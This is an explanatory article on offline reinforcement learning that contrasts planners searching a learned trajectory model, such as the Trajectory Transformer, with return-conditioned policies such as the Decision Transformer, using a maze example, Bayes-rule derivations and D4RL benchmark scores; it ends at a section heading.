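# Planner or Policy: Searching a Learned Trajectory Model versus Predicting Actions Directly

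## What is a trajectory model, and how does a planner differ from a policy?

A trajectory model is a generative model of recorded behaviour. It learns a probability distribution over whole sequences of states, actions and rewards from data such as the logs of a robot moving about a building. Because the logs record both what the robot did and what happened next, the model covers both the robot's behaviour and how the world around it changes.

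Two common kinds of system use such a model to choose actions. A planner generates several possible futures from the model, scores them, and carries out the start of the best one. A conditioned policy takes a specified result, such as a high total reward, and samples the next action that went with that result in the recordings. The two can share training data and even weights, but they do not always pick the same action. Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act to collect reward.

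### A robot in a maze

In a simple example, a robot moves through a maze that contains a charging station. At each time step, the robot is in a state (its position and speed), takes an action (a push in some direction), and receives a reward, which is a number (here, 1 on reaching the charger and 0 otherwise). The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, though many authors give later rewards less weight. The return-to-go is the part of that sum still to come. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot has observed so far to an action, or to a probability for each action. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from a state and a first action, if the robot then follows a given policy.

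A world model predicts what follows from a given state and action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the narrow sense of the term common in reinforcement learning with a wider one that includes many kinds of general-purpose simulators. In the narrow sense, a world model is a learned transition function with a reward predictor, and this is the useful sense for telling planners from policies.

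Offline reinforcement learning means learning to act well from a log of the robot's past runs, without running the robot again. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list advantages it might have over plain imitation. The learner could tell good runs from bad ones, though this is hard when some runs were merely lucky. It could also join good parts of different runs into a new route, which is called stitching. For example, if one run went from A to B and another from B to C, the learner could combine them to get from A to C.

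### Generating a sequence

Most methods in this field use one of two kinds of network. One is the transformer, which treats a sequence as a string of discrete symbols called tokens. It takes in all the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A sampling routine then picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again. For a trajectory, the tokens represent states, actions and rewards in the order they occurred. Training raises the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next.

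A diffusion model works on the whole sample at once, so one trained on trajectories can generate the first and last time steps of a run together. In training, engineers add random noise to recorded examples and teach the network to remove it. To generate a new sample, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove a little at each step until the result resembles the training data.

### One distribution, several questions

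The probability of a run splits into a product of simpler pieces. If the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, then

p(run) = p(s₁) · p(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | s₂) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

where s is a state, a is an action, and the bar means "given". The factors alternate between the actor and the world. Where the state is incomplete, each factor has to depend on the whole history, which is how a transformer treats it anyway. The split is not unique. As Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out, one can equally predict the next observation first and then infer the action that led to it.

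Numbers make the pieces easier to tell apart. Say the log holds 100 runs through one junction. The robot turned left in 80 of them and right in 20. Eight of the left turns and ten of the right turns ended at the charger, so 18 runs have a return of 1. Writing s′ for the next state and R for the return, four conditional distributions are of interest:

- p(a | s): what did the robot tend to do here? Sampling from this gives a cloned policy, an imitation of the log. It turns right 20% of the time.
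- p(s′ | s, a): where does a right turn lead? This is the world model.
- p(R | s, a): how did runs turn out after this action? The average is a value estimate, 0.5 for right and 0.1 for left.
- p(a | s, R): among the runs that ended with this return, which way did the robot turn? This is a conditioned policy. Given R = 1, it turns right in 10 cases out of 18, or 56%.

Bayes' rule ties them together:

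p(a | s, R) = p(a | s) · p(R | s, a) / p(R | s)

For the right turn that is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.18, which again comes to 56%. So the conditioned policy is the cloned policy reweighted by how well each action turned out. It improves on imitation, but the formula still includes the cloned policy's tendency to turn left. A rule that took the action with the higher value estimate would turn right every time.

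The value estimate is also limited because 0.5 describes a right turn followed by whatever the robot used to do next, and half of those runs may have been heading somewhere else. A system that also chooses the later actions might find a route after the right turn that always reaches the charger.

### Choosing actions as inference

The condition need not be an exact return. It can be a vaguer statement such as "this run is good", and an approach called control as inference builds a whole theory of action on that idea. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. He adds a yes-or-no variable O at each time step, meaning that the step is optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must not be positive, but subtracting the largest possible reward from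 all of them takes care of that. Multiplying over the steps of a run gives

p(run | O) ∝ p(run) · exp(total reward)

Choosing an action then means computing the conditional distribution p(a | s, O). Dividing the reward by a temperature adjusts how strongly good runs are preferred, and a lower temperature makes the preference stronger. At the junction, a temperature of 1 gives a 28% chance of turning right. A temperature of 0.1 gives 56%, the same as conditioning on the top return, R = 1. In this example, conditioning on the top return is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

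Levine assumes for simplicity that the prior over actions is uniform. In a trajectory model, the prior is the behaviour distribution, which is the distribution of actions and trajectories in the log. He notes that any such prior can be included in the reward instead, so inference in a trajectory model optimizes the reward plus the log-probability of each action in the data. This penalizes actions that are unlikely in the log, and only a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty.

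People like the framework for its generality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that any method for computing conditional distributions becomes a candidate method of control. Janner (2023) applies this idea in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, reusing techniques from text and image generation as planning algorithms.

A problem arises when the world is random. Suppose a safe corridor always carries a penalty of 2 points, while a shortcut along a ledge carries a penalty of 1 point half the time and 6 points when the robot falls. The shortcut is worse on average, at 3.5 points. But exponentiating the negative penalty of each outcome and then averaging gives the ledge a weight of about 0.185, against 0.135 for the corridor, because the lucky outcome dominates the average. With no prior preference between the two, the inferred policy takes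 the ledge 58% of the time. Levine explains that conditioning on success changes the predicted dynamics along with the actions, as though the robot could influence whether it slips. He corrects this by holding the dynamics at their true values and letting only the policy vary. That puts the *average* penalty inside the exponential, and the chance of taking the ledge drops to 18%.

Researchers disagree about how much of the original idea survives this repair. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that planning is its own type of inference, and that the types earlier authors borrowed for it are adequate only where there is little randomness. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, drops the optimality variable and infers a distribution over policies instead of runs, weighting each policy by the exponential of its *expected*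 return. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) rejects the exponentiated reward as a stand-in for the probability that an action is optimal, because the resulting posteriors can be arbitrarily poor. This causes failures in tasks that need deep exploration, so it probably matters less offline, where there is no exploring to do. The ledge problem remains offline, because a model trained on a fixed log can still rate an action highly because of a lucky outcome.

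### What happens at decision time

Mathematically, planning and conditioning can look like two ways of querying the same distribution. The remaining difference is what the system computes when it has to act.

Janner describes planning as fitting a model that predicts the future from the past, then using it to predict the outcomes of candidate action sequences and select the best. The system makes these predictions while it is deciding, which he calls "planning in the now", borrowing an existing phrase. At the junction, a planner generates several continuations, each with its own predicted positions and rewards, and compares them. It usually executes only the first action of the best one, then plans again from wherever the robot ends up, a practice called receding-horizon control. A planner can instead steer a single predicted future towards the goal while generating it.

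A conditioned policy takes the current state and the target and outputs an action directly, without ever predicting the robot's position.

A planner and a policy can share the same architecture. The Trajectory Transformer and the Decision Transformer are both transformers that learn from logged trajectories, but the Trajectory Transformer searches over predicted sequences, while the Decision Transformer takes a target return and outputs the next action. Diffusion models can also be either. Diffuser denoises whole trajectories, including states. Diffusion Policy, a robotics method that Zhu classes with supervised policy learning, denoises a short sequence of actions from the history so far. It commits to several actions at once but does not predict their results, so it is a policy under this definition.

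A system built with a world model can still be a policy. Engineers can train a policy on simulated runs inside a learned world model and then deploy the policy alone. Zhu calls this amortising the optimisation into the policy's parameters. The system compares futures during training, then acts without comparing them at decision time. A rule that looks up two value estimates and takes the larger is also a policy, because each estimate sums up many futures in one number and the rule generates none of them.

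This definition is based on the steps an engineer could list by reading the code that calls the network. It leaves open whether something like a search happens inside a single pass through the network, which is a separate and harder question.

### The D4RL score

Comparisons between these methods rely largely on one benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Each task pairs a fixed dataset with a simulator for testing. One group of tasks, Maze2D, is close to the robot example. To produce the data, a hand-written controller drives a ball to one random goal after another for one to four million steps. Methods are then tested on finding the shortest path to a single fixed goal. The tasks are meant to test stitching, since most of the data shows the ball heading to other goals.

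Other tasks involve simulated walking and running bodies called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Papers refer to their datasets by the same few names. "Medium" data come from a policy whose training was stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains all the data collected while training that policy up to that point, and "medium-expert" is half expert runs and half weaker ones.

Raw returns differ wildly between tasks, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

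score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches uniformly random actions and 100 matches an expert. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135. A policy cloned from the medium data had a return of 4,196.4 in the original tests, which gives a score of 36.1. On the largest maze, cloning scored 5.0, about what one would expect given that the ball in the training data was mostly going elsewhere.

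The meaning of "expert" depends on the task. In Maze2D, the expert is the controller that produced the data. In the walking and running tasks, it is a trained reinforcement learning agent. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot replaces the ball, the expert score is an estimate of the best possible score. A method can outscore the first two experts and get more than 100, as cloning did with 111.9 on Hopper's medium-expert data.

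Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) write in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default offline benchmark but depends on unmaintained software. Their replacement library regenerates the D4RL tasks and adds new walking and running datasets with stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times the old reference on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A score of 100 is therefore harder to reach on the new datasets, and the old and new scores are not directly comparable.

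D4RL has a more awkward gap when used to compare planners with conditioned policies. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explore randomness in the environment in any depth, and randomness is what makes inference over runs go wrong. A method that would take the ledge can therefore score very well on D4RL. OGBench, a newer suite of 85 datasets, is designed to test stitching, long-horizon reasoning and robustness to randomness, as *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) notes.

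## How does the Trajectory Transformer search a learned model?

The Trajectory Transformer is a planner that combines two tools from language processing. A transformer learns to predict logged runs, and a beam search uses its predictions to choose an action. The system replans after every action, as in receding-horizon control. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) wanted to see how many of the usual components of reinforcement learning a sequence model could replace.

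### Turning a run into tokens

A transformer of this kind needs discrete symbols, but joint angles and velocities are continuous. Janner and colleagues therefore cut the range of each dimension into 100 bins and replace every number with the index of its bin. Hopper, the simulated one-legged body in D4RL, has 11 state dimensions and 3 action dimensions. With the reward and the return-to-go, each time step becomes 16 tokens:

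s¹, s², …, s¹¹, a¹, a², a³, r, R

*Beam Search Description*, a companion note to the paper, uses 10-step plans, which are 160 tokens long for Hopper. The final version of the paper uses 15-step plans, or 240 tokens.

The paper tests two ways of drawing the bins. Uniform bins all have the same width, while quantile bins all hold the same number of training points. Uniform bins preserve distances, but outliers can make them too wide. Suppose a joint's velocity is nearly always between −1 and 1 but reaches 49 in one bad fall. A hundred uniform bins would each be 0.5 wide, so almost all the data would fall into four of them. Quantile bins would be narrow where the data are dense.

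Using one token per dimension makes the sequences long, but it lets the network represent distributions of almost any shape. A common alternative is to predict the next state as a bell curve. If the logged robot passed a pillar sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a single bell curve would be centred on the pillar. A network that outputs a probability for each bin can put half the probability on each side and none in the middle. It then predicts the next dimension given the bin it has just chosen, which keeps the dimensions consistent. However, no prediction can be more precise than the width of a bin.

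### One loss for everything

Training maximises the log-probability of each recorded token given the tokens before it. Summed over the time steps of a run, the objective is

Σₜ [ log P(sₜ | history) + log P(aₜ | sₜ, history) + log P(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, history) ]

where the state and action terms are themselves sums over dimensions. The return-to-go adds one more term of the same form. The state term trains a world model, the action term trains a cloned policy, and the return-to-go term trains a value estimate. One network learns all of them. It is small by the standards of language models, with four layers, and training took 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor.

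The formula weights every token equally, but the paper's code, *trajectory transformer* (2021), weights errors on action tokens five times as heavily as errors on other tokens. The code also replaces the reward with −100 at any step where a run ends in failure, such as a fall, so plans that lead to a fall should score badly.

In the code, the return-to-go comes after the action within each step, and a mask stops all later tokens from attending to it. The network can therefore predict a return, but a user can't set that token to request one, as they could with a Decision Transformer. Any improvement in the robot's performance over the logged behavior has to come from the search.

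### Three versions of the search

Beam search extends several partial sequences at once and keeps only the best ones. In its standard form, it adds one token at a time and ranks sequences by their probability. With 100 bins per token and room for 256 sequences, the search can keep every possible first token. There are 10,000 possible combinations of two tokens, so from the second token on, it discards most of the candidates.

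Janner and colleagues use this procedure in three ways. The first is imitation, which needs no changes to the procedure. The search starts from the current state, looks for the most probable continuation, and passes the first action in that continuation to the robot.

The second version reaches a chosen goal. A transformer's predictions can depend only on earlier tokens, so the goal state goes at the front of the sequence, where it can influence every later prediction. During training, the goal is the last state of the same recorded run. The search still looks for the most probable sequence, but conditioning on the goal directs it toward sequences that end there. This worked without any rewards in a simulated set of four connected rooms. On small grid-world maps that the network had not seen in training, it reached 94% of the goals.

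The third version seeks reward and is the one behind the main benchmark results. It replaces probability with a predicted return:

score after h steps = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰRₕ

Here γ is a discount of 0.99 per step, and Rₕ is the predicted return-to-go after step h. Without Rₕ, the search would ignore rewards after the plan ends. The network learned R from the log, so R predicts the return if the robot goes back to its recorded behaviour after the plan. Janner and colleagues accept this because R only guides the search, which chooses the first 15 actions itself.

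### One step of the search, with numbers

The network predicts a reward only once per time step, so the reward-seeking search has to compare whole steps instead of single tokens. At each planned step, the released code does the following:

1. It makes two copies of each of its 128 partial plans.
2. It samples an action for each of the 256 copies.
3. It predicts the reward and return-to-go for each copy.
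4. It keeps the 128 copies with the highest scores.
5. It predicts the next state for those 128.

Take a smaller search that keeps only two plans, P and Q, and ignores the discount. Plan P has collected a predicted reward of 2 so far, and plan Q has collected nothing. Each is copied twice and extended by one action:

| Candidate | Reward so far | Reward now | Return-to-go | Score | Probability of the plan |
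|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0.30 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Q1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Q2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.15 |

The search keeps Q1 and P1. If it ranked the candidates only by the rewards so far, it would keep P2 and P1 and discard the best plan. The imitation search would rank them by the last column and keep P1 and Q2.

The code decodes each kind of token differently. For states, it takes the most probable bin in each dimension. For rewards and returns, it averages over all the bins, so the 9 for Q1 might be the average of a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 0. It samples only the actions at random. Two plans with the same actions therefore have the same predicted future, and the search never considers the less likely states an action might lead to.

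### Why the candidates come from the model

A search that maximises predicted reward tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose the log contains only gentle pushes. The network will still predict a reward for a full-force push, but no data corrected that prediction. If the predicted reward happens to be huge, a search over all possible pushes will choose full force. Janner and colleagues compare this to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier.

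Their planner is less exposed because it samples every candidate action from the network's own prediction of what the logged robot would do, so it rarely tries a full-force push. *trajectory transformer* narrows the choice further. By default, it discards the least probable bins in each action dimension, up to 60% of the total probability, and samples from the rest. The paper's appendix instead describes sampling from the 20 most probable of 100 bins.

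Once the search has sampled an action, the action's probability no longer affects whether it is chosen, unlike in control as inference. This is why Q1 could win in the table despite its probability of 0.05.

The cut-off can also remove good actions. At the junction in the maze, turning right was better, but the logged robot did so only 20% of the time. If left and right were two bins, the code's default setting would discard the right turn before the search scored it, so the robot would go left every time. The rule in the appendix would keep both options.

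The best evidence that sampling from the model helps comes from the Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP), a later system whose search also draws candidates from a learned distribution. In *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drew the candidates uniformly instead, and the average score on walking and running tasks fell by 37.9%, even though TAP also penalises improbable plans when it scores them. Making that penalty almost irrelevant lowered the score by 30.2%, and making it dominate, so that the planner mostly imitated the logged behaviour, lowered it by 20.2%. On these tasks, then, TAP needed both to seek reward and to stay close to the logged behaviour.

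Sampling from the model does not make the predictions correct. The search still picks the highest of many imperfect estimates, and the highest is more likely than most to be an overestimate. It also offers no protection against the lucky outcomes in the ledge example. Janner (2022), in *Sequence modeling solutions for reinforcement learning problems*, acknowledges another cost, which is that the method depends more on its training distribution than conventional dynamic programming does. (Dynamic programming computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.)

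### With a short enough plan, the planner is a cloned policy

Janner and colleagues point out a limiting case of the imitation search. If the predicted sequence is only as long as the action, which is three tokens for Hopper, the search stops before it predicts a reward or a next state. It then looks only for the most probable action in the current state, which is what a cloned policy does. This case uses the same weights and search procedure as a longer search and differs only in sequence length.

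The reward-seeking search has a similar limiting case, which follows from the released code. With a horizon of one step, the code samples 256 actions from the cloned policy, estimates the return of each and takes the action with the highest estimate. The system is still a policy in this case because it never predicts a next state, though it is usually a better policy than the clone. With a horizon of two or more steps, the code also predicts where each surviving action leads, which makes the system a planner.

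Whether the Trajectory Transformer acts as a policy or a planner depends on a search setting, so an engineer could not tell which it was from the trained weights alone.

### How accurate were the predictions?

Planning 15 steps ahead is only useful if the predictions stay accurate for that long. Earlier planners commonly used models that predict a single step and then feed each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors accumulate. Janner and colleagues compared the Trajectory Transformer with one such model, an ensemble from the planning method PETS. Both learned from runs of a simulated humanoid under one trained policy. They tuned the ensemble's size and layers but could not get accurate predictions for more than a few dozen steps. The Trajectory Transformer's predictions still looked like real runs after 100 steps.

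They also measured how quickly the predictions became less accurate. They sampled 1,000 predicted runs from a fixed starting point, estimated the distribution of states at each time step, and checked how probable the states of real, held-out runs were under that distribution. The Trajectory Transformer's accuracy declined much more slowly than the ensemble's.

A version of the transformer that could see only one past step did about as well, so long memory does not appear to explain the difference. The paper concludes that the architecture and the token-by-token prediction of states account for much of the gain. Memory mattered more when each state dimension was hidden with 50% probability, since the network then had to fill in the missing values from earlier steps.

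This was a striking result in 2021, but the test was favourable. It measures how well the network continues the behaviour it learned from when it also predicts the actions. A reward-seeking planner needs predictions of what would happen if the robot behaved better than usual, and predictions about unusual behaviour may be less accurate.

### Scores on D4RL

The main results cover nine walking and running datasets. The competing scores come from other papers.

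| Dataset | Cloned policy | Decision Transformer | Trajectory Transformer, uniform | Trajectory Transformer, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 59.9 | 86.8 | 40.8 | 95.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 79.6 | 107.6 | 106.0 | 110.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 36.6 | 108.1 | 91.0 | 101.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 43.1 | 42.6 | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| Hopper medium | 63.9 | 67.6 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
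| Walker2d medium | 77.3 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 79.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 4.3 | 36.6 | 44.1 | 41.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 27.6 | 82.7 | 99.4 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 36.9 | 66.6 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| **Average** | 47.7 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 78.9 |

The planner's average score is higher than the Decision Transformer's with quantile bins and lower with uniform bins, but nearly all of the gap between the two kinds of bin comes from one dataset, HalfCheetah medium-expert. The velocities there cover such a wide range that uniform bins are too coarse to reproduce the expert's movements. On the other eight datasets, the planner averages 76.9 with quantile bins and 76.6 with uniform bins, while the Decision Transformer averages 73.2.

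The lead over the Decision Transformer shouldn't all be credited to search, because the two systems also differ in how they represent numbers and what they learn to predict. Some of the gaps are also within the noise. On Walker2d medium-expert, for example, the quantile version trails by 6.2 points, with a standard error of 6.8. Conservative Q-learning, which learns cautious value estimates and does no planning, averaged 77.6 on the same datasets.

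These tasks may not need much planning. They give a reward at nearly every step, so a planner can evaluate a plan without looking far ahead. According to a comment in *trajectory transformer*, shortening the plans and narrowing the beam doesn't hurt performance on HalfCheetah, though Hopper and Walker2d are more sensitive. Jiang and colleagues found that TAP lost only 12.9% of its average score when it planned 3 steps ahead instead of 15. The sparse-reward AntMaze tasks require more planning, and for those Janner and colleagues replaced the predicted return-to-go with a separately trained value function.

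The paper also tests the imitation search on data from expert policies, where it scored 104% of the expert reference on Hopper and 109% on Walker2d. The paper calls this perhaps unsurprising, because ordinary behavior cloning can already reproduce these experts. The result does show that a search designed for text can control a simulated body without making it fall over.

### Making the search faster

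Janner and colleagues reported that the original planner could take several seconds to choose one action, which is too slow for real-time control of most physical systems.

Planning is slow because the model generates tokens one at a time. To plan 15 steps for Hopper, the released code generates 75 action, reward and return tokens and 154 state tokens, so choosing a single action takes 229 sequential passes through the network. In the original code, each pass also repeats the calculations for all the earlier tokens in its context. The project's page now links to a faster version by Alexander Nikulin that stores and reuses those calculations.

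Jiang and colleagues timed the original method on one graphics card. It took 1.5 seconds per decision on Hopper and 32 seconds on a simulated robotic hand task, which needs many more tokens per step because it has many more dimensions. The decisions in a full 1,000-step Hopper run therefore take 25 minutes.

TAP, the proposed replacement, shortens the sequence. An encoder learns to summarise every three steps of a run as one of 512 codes. A decoder takes the current state and a series of codes and reconstructs the states, actions, rewards and returns. A transformer learns which codes are likely from a given state, and the beam search runs over codes. A 15-step plan is five codes long, regardless of the number of joints.

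TAP made each decision within 0.05 seconds, and the time hardly grew with the number of dimensions. It was faster than the Trajectory Transformer and scored about the same on average across 12 walking and running datasets (82.5 against 82.2). On the more complicated robotic hand tasks, TAP averaged 51.9 and the Trajectory Transformer 20.1.

However, Jiang and colleagues note that TAP cannot easily predict what a particular sequence of raw actions would lead to, because each code stands for a piece of behaviour together with its consequences. TAP therefore has no world model in the narrow sense, but it is still a planner. Jiang and colleagues also say it is unclear whether TAP would work unmodified in an environment with random outcomes, because it does not separate the randomness of the world from that of the logged behaviour.

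*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025) addresses that problem. Its planner also uses codes for multi-step actions, but it replaces beam search with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes over many iterations. Preparing part of the tree in advance gave better results with less delay than an ordinary tree search.

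*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) still uses beam search, but combines it with a diffusion model that proposes whole sequences of actions. The planner keeps the most promising sequences and makes several copies of each. It then adds noise to the copies and removes it, which changes the later actions while the earlier ones stay fixed. As in the Trajectory Transformer, the candidates come from a learned model of behaviour, but the planner does not have to build them one number at a time.

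The slow work can also be done before the robot is running. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Trajectory Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one transformer to predict states and another to predict rewards. They alter the actions in recorded runs, predict what would have followed, and add the simulated runs to the training data for an ordinary offline method, which produces the policy the robot runs. In one variant, a beam search selects the simulated runs with the highest rewards. The extra data improved the scores in 30 of 36 combinations of method and dataset, and improved the Decision Transformer's score on every dataset.

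## How does a Decision Transformer choose an action without searching?

Given a target return, a Decision Transformer runs its network once to choose an action, because it predicts no states and has no candidate plans to compare. By contrast, the original Trajectory Transformer runs its network 229 times to choose one action on Hopper. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) wanted to see whether predicting actions from a target return could replace the value functions that most reinforcement learning methods rely on.

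### The training data and the loss

Before training, a program labels every step of every recorded run with its return-to-go. It can only do this in hindsight, once the run is over and the rewards are known. The network then trains on sequences of the form

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R is the return-to-go. The rewards themselves are left out, since past rewards would not tell the network what result to aim for. Unlike in the Trajectory Transformer, the return-to-go comes before the action, so the action can depend on it.

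Each item is a single token, however many dimensions it has. A learned linear layer turns the whole state into one vector, so a step of Hopper takes 3 tokens instead of 16, and the numbers don't have to be sorted into bins. The network receives only the most recent 20 steps on the walking and running tasks, and the most recent 30 on most of the Atari video games that Chen and colleagues also used.

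At each state token, the network predicts the action recorded there. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded joystick move in Atari, and the squared difference between the predicted and recorded continuous forces in Hopper. It has no term for predicting states, rewards or returns, so the trained network has no output that predicts the result of an action.

On continuous tasks, the network outputs the average of the actions that fit the request instead of sampling one of them, because the average minimises the squared error. This average can fall between two good routes, like the bell curve in the pillar example. The recent history may prevent this by showing which way the robot is already heading.

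### The control loop

To run the system, an engineer picks a target return and repeats these steps until the episode ends:

1. Give the network the target, the current state and the recent history.
2. Execute the action it outputs.
3. Observe the reward and the new state.
4. Subtract the reward from the target.

Chen and colleagues used a target of 3,600 on Hopper. If the first step earns 3 points, the next target is 3,597. The subtraction keeps the input consistent with the training data, where each return-to-go equals the previous one minus the reward just received. If the robot stumbles, the network receives the new state and chooses the next action.

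Choosing the target return takes some judgement. Chen and colleagues used roughly expert-level returns for Hopper and Walker2d, but half the expert level for HalfCheetah, where the data contained lower returns. On Atari they used either one or five times the highest return in the dataset. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), practitioners usually start with a target above the highest theoretically possible return, to push the network towards better actions.

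### Upside-down reinforcement learning

The loop is older than the Decision Transformer. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed a method that takes a desired reward and a time limit as input and outputs an action, whereas most reinforcement learning methods predict the reward that an action will bring. Any stretch of past experience can serve as a training example, because its actions show one way to earn that reward in that amount of time. A run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches.

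Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built working versions and illustrated the idea with a tiny environment. From state s₀, action a₁ earns 2 points and leads to s₁, while action a₂ earns 1 point and ends the run. From s₁, the only action is a₃, which costs 1 point. The recorded runs then give this table:

| State | Desired return | Steps allowed | Action |
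|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

In the third row, the way to finish with 1 point after two steps is to gain 2 and then lose 1. A planner would find this by predicting the second step. The table has the answer because a recorded run took that route.

With more data, each entry becomes the fraction of recorded stretches with a given starting state, length and return that began with a particular action. Srivastava and colleagues point out that searching the dataset to calculate these fractions for every request would take a lot of computation, and that many requests would have no exact match. They therefore train a network to approximate the fractions, including for requests with no match. The network replaces the search through recorded experience, so it can choose an action without the dataset.

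Their control loop subtracts each reward from the target return and counts down the steps remaining. Subtracting a negative reward raises the target and can make it unachievable, which they saw happen in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. When testing, they therefore cap the target at an estimate of the best achievable return.

Their system gathers its own data, whereas the Decision Transformer learns from a fixed log. It keeps its best runs, trains on them, collects new runs with target returns at or somewhat above the average of the top few, and adds these to the collection. Chen and colleagues consider the main practical differences to be their use of a transformer and a longer history.

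### What conditioning on a return computes

The target reweights the recorded behaviour by Bayes' rule, as at the maze junction:

p(a | s, R) ∝ p(a | s) · p(R | s, a)

The first factor is how often the recorded actor took the action, and the second is how often the requested return followed. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive this formula for the whole family of methods in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*

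The second factor may seem to require looking ahead, since it is a sum over everything that could happen after the action:

p(R | s, a) = Σ p(continuation | s, a), over all continuations with return R

A planner could estimate this sum by generating continuations. A Decision Transformer does not need to, because every recorded run already contains a real continuation, and the return-to-go label gives its total reward. Training on many labelled runs replaces the explicit sum. The network also learns p(a | s, R) directly instead of computing the two factors separately, so it can output an action for a requested return without being able to estimate how likely that return is.

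Under the formula, conditioning also cannot select an action that never appears in the log, because its probability is zero and reweighting cannot raise it. If the requested return never followed from this state, every action gets a weight of zero and the formula is undefined. The network will still output an action, but only by extrapolating from other requested returns. Setting the target above the theoretical maximum relies on this extrapolation.

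At the junction, the conditioned policy still turns left 44% of the time, even though left turns usually failed. This is not necessarily a mistake if nothing in the maze is random and the state includes the time left. Eight recorded runs reached the charger after turning left, so a route exists. The robot conditions on success at every later step, so it follows one of the successful continuations instead of a typical one. Under these assumptions, a robot with a perfectly trained network reaches the charger whichever way it turns.

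Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no randomness after the start, conditioning on the best achievable return gives an optimal policy, as long as the logged data contain that return from every starting state. The guarantee does not extend to environments with much randomness, and conditioning on returns cannot in general combine parts of different runs into a better one.

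### Does the target control the result?

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and measured the returns the network achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. A single network can therefore reproduce many levels of skill, depending on the target. On Seaquest, the network could exceed the best return in its data when given a higher target. It still played poorly, scoring 2.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100.

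A sceptic could say that the method just imitates the best runs. To check, Chen and colleagues ranked the data by return, kept only the top part, and cloned that:

| Data | Decision Transformer | Clone of best 10% | Clone of best 25% | Clone of best 40% | Clone of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight control datasets | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
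| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The sceptic has a good case on the control datasets, which come from the three D4RL bodies and a simulated reaching arm. Cloning the best 10% does as well as the Decision Transformer, and possibly better, since the paper's individual scores for the Decision Transformer average 54.9, not the printed 56.1. But the comparison favours cloning in one respect, because finding the best percentage requires testing several in the environment.

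On Atari, by contrast, the Decision Transformer beat every clone on three of the four games. The training data was only 1% of what was available, and a tenth of that was too little to learn from, whereas the Decision Transformer could also use the poor runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that cloning only the best runs discards information in the other runs about how to act in the environment. But a conditioned policy has more to learn because it has to cover every level of return, which can cancel some of the benefit.

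### Why does the history help?

Chen and colleagues also reduced the history on Atari to a single step. The score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. The drop was surprising because each state already included several video frames, which researchers usually consider enough to choose a move.

Decision Transformer hypothesizes that the history helps the network identify which policy produced the data. The Atari log comes from one agent at many stages of its training, and two versions of that agent might make different moves in the same state. A few seconds of play can show which version it was. This hypothesis would fit the Trajectory Transformer's humanoid test, where a model that saw only one past step predicted about as well as the full one. All the data in that test came from a single policy, so the model didn't need the history to identify it.

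### Connecting an action to a distant reward

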